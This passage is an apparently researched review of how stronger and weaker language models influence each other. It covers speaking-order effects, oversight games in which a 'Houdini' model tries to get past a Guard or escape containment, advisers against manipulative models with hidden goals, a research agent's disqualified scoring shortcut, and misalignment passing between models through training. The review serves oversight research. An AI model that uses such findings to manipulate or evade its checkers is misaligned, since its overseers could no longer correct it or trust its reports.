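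That gap may still reflect obedience more than deference to status. In Barkett's pilot, the prompts described only credentials and expertise, and the gap was 6 points (p = 0.23). It grew to 35 points after the prompts assigned roles and stated whose judgment took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following instructions about how much weight to give each opinion.

Cho and colleagues' results also suggest that a peer's credentials alone have little influence. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when it had a high school diploma. On one opinion survey, the figures were 76% and 71%, compared with 61% when the prompt didn't mention education. On that survey, mentioning a high school diploma raised the rate by 10 points, while replacing it with a graduate degree added only 5 more. An experimenter who compares a labelled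 speaker with an unlabelled one could therefore easily overestimate the effect of status.

The effect of a label also depends on the model receiving the message. When Huang and colleagues presented the misleading messages as coming from an authority, resistance on general factual questions fell from 45% to 32% for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 9% to 27% for Mistral 7B.

### One argument at two levels of confidence

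To test stated confidence alone, the experimenter should write the argument once and change only the statement of confidence. If a model writes one version to sound sure and another to sound doubtful, it will probably change the reasons and the length as well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a ready-made set of phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. Two of them appear in this pair of messages for the hospital:

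| Stated confidence | Message to the small model |
|---|---|
| High (90% to 100%) | Forty hospitals have installed this fix without an outage, and an attacker could use the flaw tonight. We should patch every server now. My confidence that this is the right plan: almost certain. |
| Low (50% to 60%) | Forty hospitals have installed this fix without an outage, and an attacker could use the flaw tonight. We should patch every server now. My confidence that this is the right plan: better than even. |

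The unsure version must state the evidence as firmly as the confident version, because "Forty hospitals may have installed this fix" would also weaken the argument. A third version with no statement of confidence would show whether sounding sure makes the speaker more persuasive, sounding unsure makes it less persuasive, or both.

"The right plan" still combines a factual claim with a priority, so the experimenter could write two pairs of messages. The first pair would vary how confidently the messages say that the fix won't cause an outage, and the second how confidently they say that speed matters more than caution here. The second pair would better test whether a value can spread, because it would give the small model no new evidence about the risk.

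The listener's confidence is also worth measuring because it can fall even when the listener's choice stays the same, as happened with one model in Qian's debates. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), listeners' confidence fell by an average of 2.93 points when none of their peers committed to an answer and by 0.33 when six did.

The listener's certainty is harder to set, because telling a model to be firm may not work. Agents that Cho and colleagues told to be stubborn changed 55% of their answers to factual questions, the same share as without the instruction. A better way is to adjust the dilemma. Suppose the small model chooses to wait in all ten runs when the chance of an attack tonight is 1%, but in only six when the chance is 20%. The experimenter can then try the same message on a firm choice and a wavering one about the same subject.

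The status labels should describe only rank, and any instruction about whose judgment takes precedence should be a separate condition. Combining three levels of stated confidence (high, low and none), three speaker labels (senior, junior and none) and two levels of listener certainty gives 18 conditions. Asking the payment question with and without a mention of the senior partner, as in Kelman's design, would then separate deference to rank from a change in the small model's own priorities.

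## Controlling for who speaks first

In the hospital's conversation, the small model proposed its plan first, yet the large model's plan won. If speaking first is an advantage, the large model overcame it, which makes its size or skill a more likely explanation. But the models took turns for six messages, so the large model also sent the last one, and that may have helped it instead. The hospital can't tell which, because it has seen only one speaking order.

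If the stronger model always speaks first, an advantage of speaking first will look like an effect of ability, and if the weaker model always does, the same advantage can hide a real effect of ability. The evidence on speaking order comes from factual answers, joint problem-solving and prompted roles, not from trained values.

### One strong model and two weak ones

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested how much a stronger model's influence on answers depends on when it speaks. They had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one debate 798 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The three agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The stronger model spoke either before both weaker ones or after them. The experiment covered ten pairs of models, such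 as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash.

They also asked each model every question alone. They scored influence only on questions where the strong and weak models' own answers differed and the group settled on one of the two, which was about 45% of questions. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group chose its answer. If the models disagree on 50 questions, and the group adopts the strong model's answer on 30, the weak model's on 15 and some other answer on 5, the strong model's influence is 30/45, or 67%.

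The strong model's influence was 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.78% in the first case and 66.43% in the second. When the strong model spoke last, two weak agents had already spoken and may have agreed with each other, so the 21-point difference in influence combines the effect of order with pressure from a majority. The difference could be smaller in a conversation between two models.

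### When the gap is small, going last costs more

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the effect of order depends on the capability gap, which they measured by solo accuracy. Leaving out the terms for particular pairs and question sets, their equation for the strong model's influence is

$$I = \beta_0 + 21.01F + 0.90G - 0.385\,FG$$

$F$ is 1 if the strong model speaks first and 0 if it speaks last. $G$ is the gap minus the average gap, which was about 21 percentage points. The last coefficient (p = .019) means that each extra point of gap reduces the benefit of going first by 0.385 points. Going last therefore costs the strong model more influence when the two models are close in ability than when it is far ahead. The equation implies these figures:

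| Capability gap | Influence if strong model is first | Influence if strong model is last | Cost of going last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 74% | 49% | 25 points |
| 21 points | 80% | 59% | 21 points |
| 35 points | 87% | 71% | 16 points |

With a gap of 10 points, the speaking order alone determines which model seems to have more influence. Order can also hide or exaggerate the effect of the gap. If the strong model spoke first in the pair with the 10-point gap and last in the pair with the 35-point gap, its influence would be 74% and 71%, and the gap would seem not to matter. If the orders were reversed, its influence would be 49% and 87%, and the gap would seem to matter far more than it does.

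The interaction may arise partly because influence can't exceed 100%, so a model that already prevails most of the time has less to gain from going first. In terms of odds, the disadvantage of going last hardly depends on the gap. The table's figures imply that speaking first multiplies the strong model's odds of prevailing by about 3.0 with a 10-point gap and 2.7 with a 35-point gap.

More influence for the strong model didn't always make the group more accurate. Keeping the strong model last, the researchers used prompts to make some agents less agreeable (readier to resist others' views) or more agreeable:

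| Prompts, with the strong model last | Strong model's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.83% | 66.43% |
| Strong model less agreeable | 68.38% | 68.08% |
| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more agreeable | 71.43% | 67.23% |

The third condition gave the strong model the most influence but lowered accuracy by almost a percentage point compared with the second. Even without these prompts, the group did better than the strong model alone (62.32%), so the weak models seem to have contributed something useful. Making them more accommodating may have suppressed that contribution, though the drop is small enough that the experiment needs repeating. An experiment on values couldn't detect this kind of loss because it has no accuracy score.

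### Order effects without a gap in ability

Speaking first can matter even when every agent is the same model. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model judge loan applications in turn, with prompts assigning them roles such as risk manager and consumer advocate. They tried all 24 speaking orders. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95%, and it was lowest when the risk manager spoke first. The approval rate also varied with larger models, although the paper gives the range as 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another. A prompted role is more like a priority, such as caution, than a factual answer is, but the study measured only loan decisions.

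In the simulated debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that spoke first won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. However, speaking order doesn't affect every outcome. When agents negotiated meeting times in *CalBench* (2026), first speakers revealed more private information than later ones (4.71 versus 3.78 on the benchmark's scale), but the meetings inconvenienced both groups about equally.

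### A strong model that adopts a weak one's method

Speaking order can also change how a strong model works. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents solve mazes. Each agent saw the same maze with a different half of the cells hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. Nobody told them how to describe the maze to each other. A pair scored 1 if it reached the exit, and generally scored lower the further away it stopped.

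OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When paired with a copy of itself, o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system and asking for the missing information. GPT-4.1 mini's opening message mostly explained the map's symbols. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its format. It still suggested coordinates, but it no longer tried to piece together the whole map and instead looked for the next good step. Across the analysed pairings, agents that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, and those that went step by step averaged 0.47.

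The weaker model influenced the stronger one here, since o3 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini's way of working after reading its message. But the influence was on style and method, not values, because both models had the same goal throughout and changed only how they described the maze and planned a route. An experimenter could easily mistake such a change for a change in values, since mapping the maze before moving looks cautious and taking the next open cell looks hasty. If a value had spread, it would also show in o3's unrelated choices.

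GPT-4.1 mini also adopted o3's conventions when o3 opened. The evidence for imitation in both directions comes from example dialogues, so it isn't clear how often either model imitates the other. Still, the opening message mattered. When Davidson and colleagues replaced o3 with a weak model after a single message, the weak models did much better than they did without that message. When o3 wrote it, o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't have given them the full route. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.

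### Strong arguments and weak teammates

A stronger speaker's good arguments may also help its partners less than expected. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of models solve puzzles about which characters were lying. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated how sound their arguments were. On puzzles with eight characters, teammates had a correction rate of 80% after GPT-5 mini gave a high-quality argument and 93% after the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did.

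Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't judge the quality of an argument well enough to benefit from it. But the two speakers had different teammates. GPT-5 mini worked with Qwen Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1 mini worked with Qwen Flash and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. When most of the team was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with only 3.6% for Flash-Lite in one team. The correction rate also seems to include teammates that were right from the start, which would favour the team with the better members. So the result is weak evidence that a speaker's strength makes its arguments less useful. A fair test would give both speakers the same teammates.

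The study also found no significant effect of "debate order", which is the order in which the agents discussed the puzzle's characters. This doesn't contradict the results on speaking first.

### What a simultaneous condition adds

If both models write their answers before reading each other's, neither speaks first. This can change who gives way, as it did for GPT-4.1 in the moral debates of Sachdeva and van Nuenen, but weak models can still influence strong ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had three agents answer at the same time in each round and read one another's previous answers. On a test of academic knowledge, debate lowered the accuracy of three Llama 3.1 8B agents by 3.8 points. When the weaker Mistral 7B replaced one of them, debate lowered the group's accuracy by 8.2 points, though some of that fall may come from Mistral abandoning its own correct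 answers. Debate raised accuracy by 3.0 points in a group of one GPT-4o mini and two weaker Llamas.

Even when models answer simultaneously, each one reads the messages in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that answers placed later had more influence. Putting agents with the right answer last raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model by more than 20 points on two reasoning tasks. This finding is compatible with an advantage for speaking first. An opening message can shape everything the others write afterwards, whereas in this study all the answers already existed and only their order changed.

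The experimenter should also score each model directly instead of having a judge combine their answers. Bajaj and colleagues removed the effect of speaking order by having their four agents decide in parallel, but their 3-billion-parameter judge then approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores.

### A procedure for two models

The following procedure adds a simultaneous condition to the value-swap design described earlier:

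1. Test both models alone on choices about payments and contracts. Don't use their first messages as the starting point, because the second speaker has already read its partner's.
2. Run the conversations with the large model opening, and again with the small one opening. Give both models the same number of messages.
3. Run a simultaneous condition with the same number of rounds. Vary whether each model reads its own previous message or its partner's first.
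4. Run self-play baselines for each condition. In the conversations with turns, compare an opener with a copy that opened and a responder with a copy that responded.
5. Retest both models without the transcript, and report the three conditions separately.

Suppose the results are as follows, averaged over the value swap. Movement is in points towards the partner, after subtracting the self-play baseline.

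| Condition | Small model's movement | Large model's movement | Large model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model opens | 24 | 8 | +16 |
| Small model opens | 9 | 19 | −10 |
| Simultaneous | 17 | 14 | +3 |

If $c$ is the large model's lead averaged over both orders and $f$ is the advantage of opening, then

$$c = \frac{16 + (-10)}{2} = 3, \qquad f = \frac{16 - (-10)}{2} = 13$$

The direction flips, so whichever model opens tends to prevail. A researcher who ran only the first condition would report that the large model dominates, and one who ran only the second would report that the small model does. Reporting only the average of 3 would hide the main finding. Whether the experiment shows that size matters depends on how precise the other figures are. If the 95% interval for the simultaneous lead runs from −4 to 10, the experiment hasn't shown an advantage for the large model. If it runs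 from 1 to 5, there probably is one, but it is much smaller than the advantage of opening.

A flip also has to be larger than chance would produce. If the large model's lead were −2 points when the small model opened, with an interval from −8 to 4, the researcher could say that the lead had shrunk but not that it had reversed. If the large model led by 20 points when it opened, 8 when the small model opened and 14 in the simultaneous condition, it would dominate in every condition, and order would change only the size of its lead.

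Sometimes the simultaneous result won't match the average of the two speaking orders. If the large model leads by 15 points when both models answer at once but by only 3 on average when they take turns, taking turns itself reduces its influence. The researcher should then claim only that the large model dominates in simultaneous exchanges.

If the model that speaks second prevails in both orders, the reason may be that it has the last word. The experimenter can test this by adding a final message from the model that spoke first. That also gives the first speaker an extra message, so another condition should give it the extra message in the middle of the conversation instead.

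The equal-size pairs in the earlier design show how much speaking first matters when neither model is larger. If $f$ is about 13 in those pairs too, the advantage of speaking first doesn't depend on a difference in size. If $f$ is much larger there, the result would match the pattern Xu and colleagues found for answers. Adding the simultaneous condition to every pairing, with its own self-play baselines, takes 15 more cells and raises the total from 4,800 conversations to 7,800.

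## What the results mean for a weaker overseer and a stronger agent

When two models work as partners, neither direction of influence is harmful in itself. The direction matters once the hospital requires the small model to approve the large one's plans. The small model should still change its verdict when the large one shows that forty hospitals installed the fix safely. But it shouldn't come to value caution less, or it will start approving the plans it is there to stop. If the large model became more cautious instead, the hospital would probably be pleased.

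*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases. The hospital could look for this difference in the results. If the large model used rational persuasion, the small one should judge the risks of the patch more accurately after their conversation, and its choices about payments should stay the same.

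Since listeners have generally mattered more than speakers, the choice of checker may matter more than the choice of agent. A checker that defers to any partner it takes to be more capable would be a poor choice, no matter how accurate it is when working alone.

### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a Guard and a usually stronger opponent, Houdini, that tries to get past it. Models played four such games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer checks programs for hidden faults, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated story.

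In each game, every model received one Elo rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as Houdini, $E_H$. The Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

Those ratings describe skill at one game. For general ability, $g$, Engels and colleagues used LMArena ratings, and they linked the two with a line that is flat at both ends:

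$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows. In between, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill, and $\alpha$ can differ between the two roles. A 400-point lead in general ability can therefore be worth much more or much less than 400 points in a particular game. These are the estimated success rates for a Guard that starts 400 points behind in general ability:

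| Game | Guard's success | Role that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

Three of these rates are close to the 9% of a plain Elo contest, but they were calculated differently. The 9% figure assumes that skill at the game equals general ability in both roles and that the Guard faces its opponent directly. Engels and colleagues instead used a separate fitted line for each role and divided oversight into steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success.

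Splitting the ability gap into steps helps only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the Guard has a 300-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the Guard is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each Guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both win 41% of the time. Without the 300-point advantage, both would win only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one Guard facing the opponent directly.

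Debate's 51.7% is the highest rate but perhaps the least impressive, since a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations from fitted lines. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they acted as adversaries only because they were prompted to.

The slopes are more informative. In Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the Guard but made almost no difference to Houdini. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that ability made models harder to persuade but hardly more persuasive. More capable models did do better as Houdini in Backdoor Code, but mainly because they more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements. When their programs met those requirements, they were no more likely than weaker models to deceive the Guard.

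A strong speaker can also help its overseer. Engels and colleagues cite earlier debate studies in which interacting with a stronger model made the judge more accurate, the kind of influence the hospital wants.

None of these games tested the Guard's priorities before and after, so the results don't show whether its values changed. A Guard can lose because it overlooked a fault in a program, even if it gives safety the same priority as before. The hospital's small model might win by rejecting tonight's rollout and still be more willing to release the suspicious payment in the morning. A 10% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a checker has a 10% chance of keeping its values.

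The same limit applies to decisions in more realistic reviews. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that every model told to influence a reviewing model shifted the reviewer's decisions, but there was no clear ranking of which models were more persuasive.

### A third model as adviser

The hospital could give its checker an adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues tested such an adviser, a third model called the warden, which reads a conversation and can privately warn the target that its partner may be manipulating it. The warden can't block messages or decide for the target.

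In a study with 120 people, a model with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. In simulations with a model as the target, the rate fell from 34.7% to 12.3%. The simulations covered 14 situations, such as hiring and access to files, and seven model families. In each family, the strongest model was the adversary and the weakest was the target. The adviser's ability made surprisingly little difference:

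| Adviser | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the target | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the adversary | 10.8% |

The weakest adviser provided almost nine-tenths as much protection as the strongest. It was also the same model as the target, so a model that fell for manipulation as a participant could apparently spot it as an observer. The hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by using a second copy of its small model as an adviser. Telling the checker to be sceptical would be cheaper and worked fairly well in a related test, though several of the advisers did better.

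Advisers also raised false alarms. When the partner was honest, adding an adviser made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision, and model targets 14.8 points less likely. If one in ten of the hospital's conversations involved a manipulative agent, an adviser with the simulated success rates would prevent about 22 bad decisions in 1,000 conversations and cause about 133. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the adviser would be worth having only if at least 40% of agents were manipulative. A hospital could still reasonably use an adviser if it considered one disastrous approval far worse than many delays.

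An adviser also has leanings of its own. In a scenario about choosing an investment, the warden reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated an honest broker's interest in the best average return as possible manipulation. A warden like this could make the hospital's checker more cautious than the hospital intended. The study measured only single decisions, so it can't show whether the wardens protected anyone's values or changed them.

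### Training a strong model on a weak one's judgments

Overseers can also influence agents through training. Here the hospital wants the large model to learn the small one's caution without picking up its mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment that began this line of research. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how far the large model got from the small model's accuracy towards the accuracy it reached when trained on correct answers:

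$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two responses people would prefer, the task closest to values.

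Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that a simplified kind of student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Two equally accurate sets of supervisors can therefore produce very different students. In one example, both sets have an average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

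This might make it easier to pass on a value. A steady preference for waiting is a simple pattern that a large model can easily represent, so the model could learn it in full without learning the supervisor's scattered mistakes. However, a strong student corrects its supervisor partly by relying on what it already learned, and when the question is about priorities, it relies on its own. Burns and colleagues' most successful method for language tasks rewarded the student for trusting its own predictions when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. With their weakest supervisor and strongest student, the method raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same method might teach the large model to ignore the small one's caution when choosing between caution and speed. Neither study gave the supervisor and student opposing values, so it isn't clear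 which effect would be larger.

Some qualities seem to pass more easily than others. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) found that fairness and robustness passed better from weak models to strong ones when both models' training encouraged them, but found no sign that privacy passed.

Later methods have recovered much more of the gap in accuracy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weak one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude found a method that recovered 97% of the gap on a set of chat tasks, compared with 23% for methods that two human researchers tuned. The method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

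One of the copies found a shortcut for the mathematics tasks. It ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose whichever answer came up most often. The researchers disqualified this shortcut, but it shows that a strong model can recover much of the gap without learning anything from its teacher, so the score doesn't measure the teacher's influence.

Developers can also copy what training did to a small model instead of copying its answers. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, compared a small model before and after training on people's preferences, then trained a large model to shift in the same way. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the target is

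$$\pi_{\text{large}}^{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}^{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}^{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}^{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to the response. Suppose training raises the small model's probability of testing the patch first from 20% to 40%, and lowers its probability of patching everything from 80% to 60%. The large model starts at 30% and 70%. With $\gamma = 1$, its probability of testing first rises to 53%. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which squares the ratio, it rises to 75%. The developer can therefore make the large model's shift bigger than the small model's.

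In the experiment, preference training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness, from 2.4 to 4.0. Applying the change from that training to a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 39.7 to 49.6, while training the larger model directly on the same preferences left it at 39.3. The much weaker model had a large influence because the developers chose to copy its change and set how strongly to apply it. The tests mainly measured helpfulness, not values, and both models came from the same family. If training had also given the small model a bad habit, this method might have amplified it.

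In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from some human choices between responses, then made further choices to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A separate scoring model rated the trained models' responses above those of their earlier versions 56.6% of the time on average, slightly more than the 53.9% achieved with human choices. But in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), weak teachers generally produced smaller initial gains in larger students.

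### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

Training can also pass on a preference that nobody meant to include. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes text that seems unrelated to it, and a student model trained on that text acquires the trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this with a teacher that favoured an animal and wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal. They found little transfer unless both models had started as the same base model. They suggest that when the two start with the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, even when the outputs are only numbers.

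Researchers still disagree about whether a shared base model is necessary for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters could pass through unrelated answers when the student was a copy of the teacher's base model, but not when it was a different model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model went from naming cats in none of 1,000 answers to naming them in a few percent after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student trained on the same numbers named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

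Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this most systematically, using small models that differed in known ways. They counted how many students ended up favouring the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
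| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates were well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually small without one. A small experiment could easily miss a gain of one or two points, which helps reconcile the conflicting results.

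Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. This also counts against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect comes from LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

A small model can influence a larger one in this way too. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next word. A teacher with 160 million parameters passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. The influence may not have been very hidden, though, because in a related test with a 410-million-parameter student, almost none of the preference passed once the researchers removed animal names from the teacher's probabilities.

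Tang and colleagues paired versions of a model saved at different points in its training and found that being a good sender and being a good receiver are separate abilities, much like persuasiveness and susceptibility in conversation. A sender score multiplied by a receiver score, with a correction for how close the two versions were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. The specific pairing therefore explained little more, although unrelated models might not fit this pattern as well.

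A student's apparent liking for bears isn't a value in the sense used here, and it may not even be a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier experiments can't establish whether the student acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept that the teacher favoured, since either would make the student name bears more often. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that the trait can also change in transfer, with students sometimes developing a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

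Misalignment is closer to a value because it can show up across many tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed to student models even when the teacher only scored text the students had written. A model that scores another's work during training can therefore pass on its misalignment along with its assessment of that work.

During training, the hospital faces the opposite danger, that traits spread from the large model to the small one. A small model retrained on the large one's plans could pick up haste even from plans that look careful, and deleting every hasty sentence might not prevent this. Using a checker with a different base model from the agent's would probably weaken the effect if the checker learns only from the text of the plans. This would be less reliable if the checker also learns from the large model's word probabilities,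 because Tang and colleagues found that matching models did not consistently spread traits more in that case. The hospital should therefore keep a copy of the checker from before the retraining and compare how the two versions handle suspicious payments before it lets the new one approve anything.
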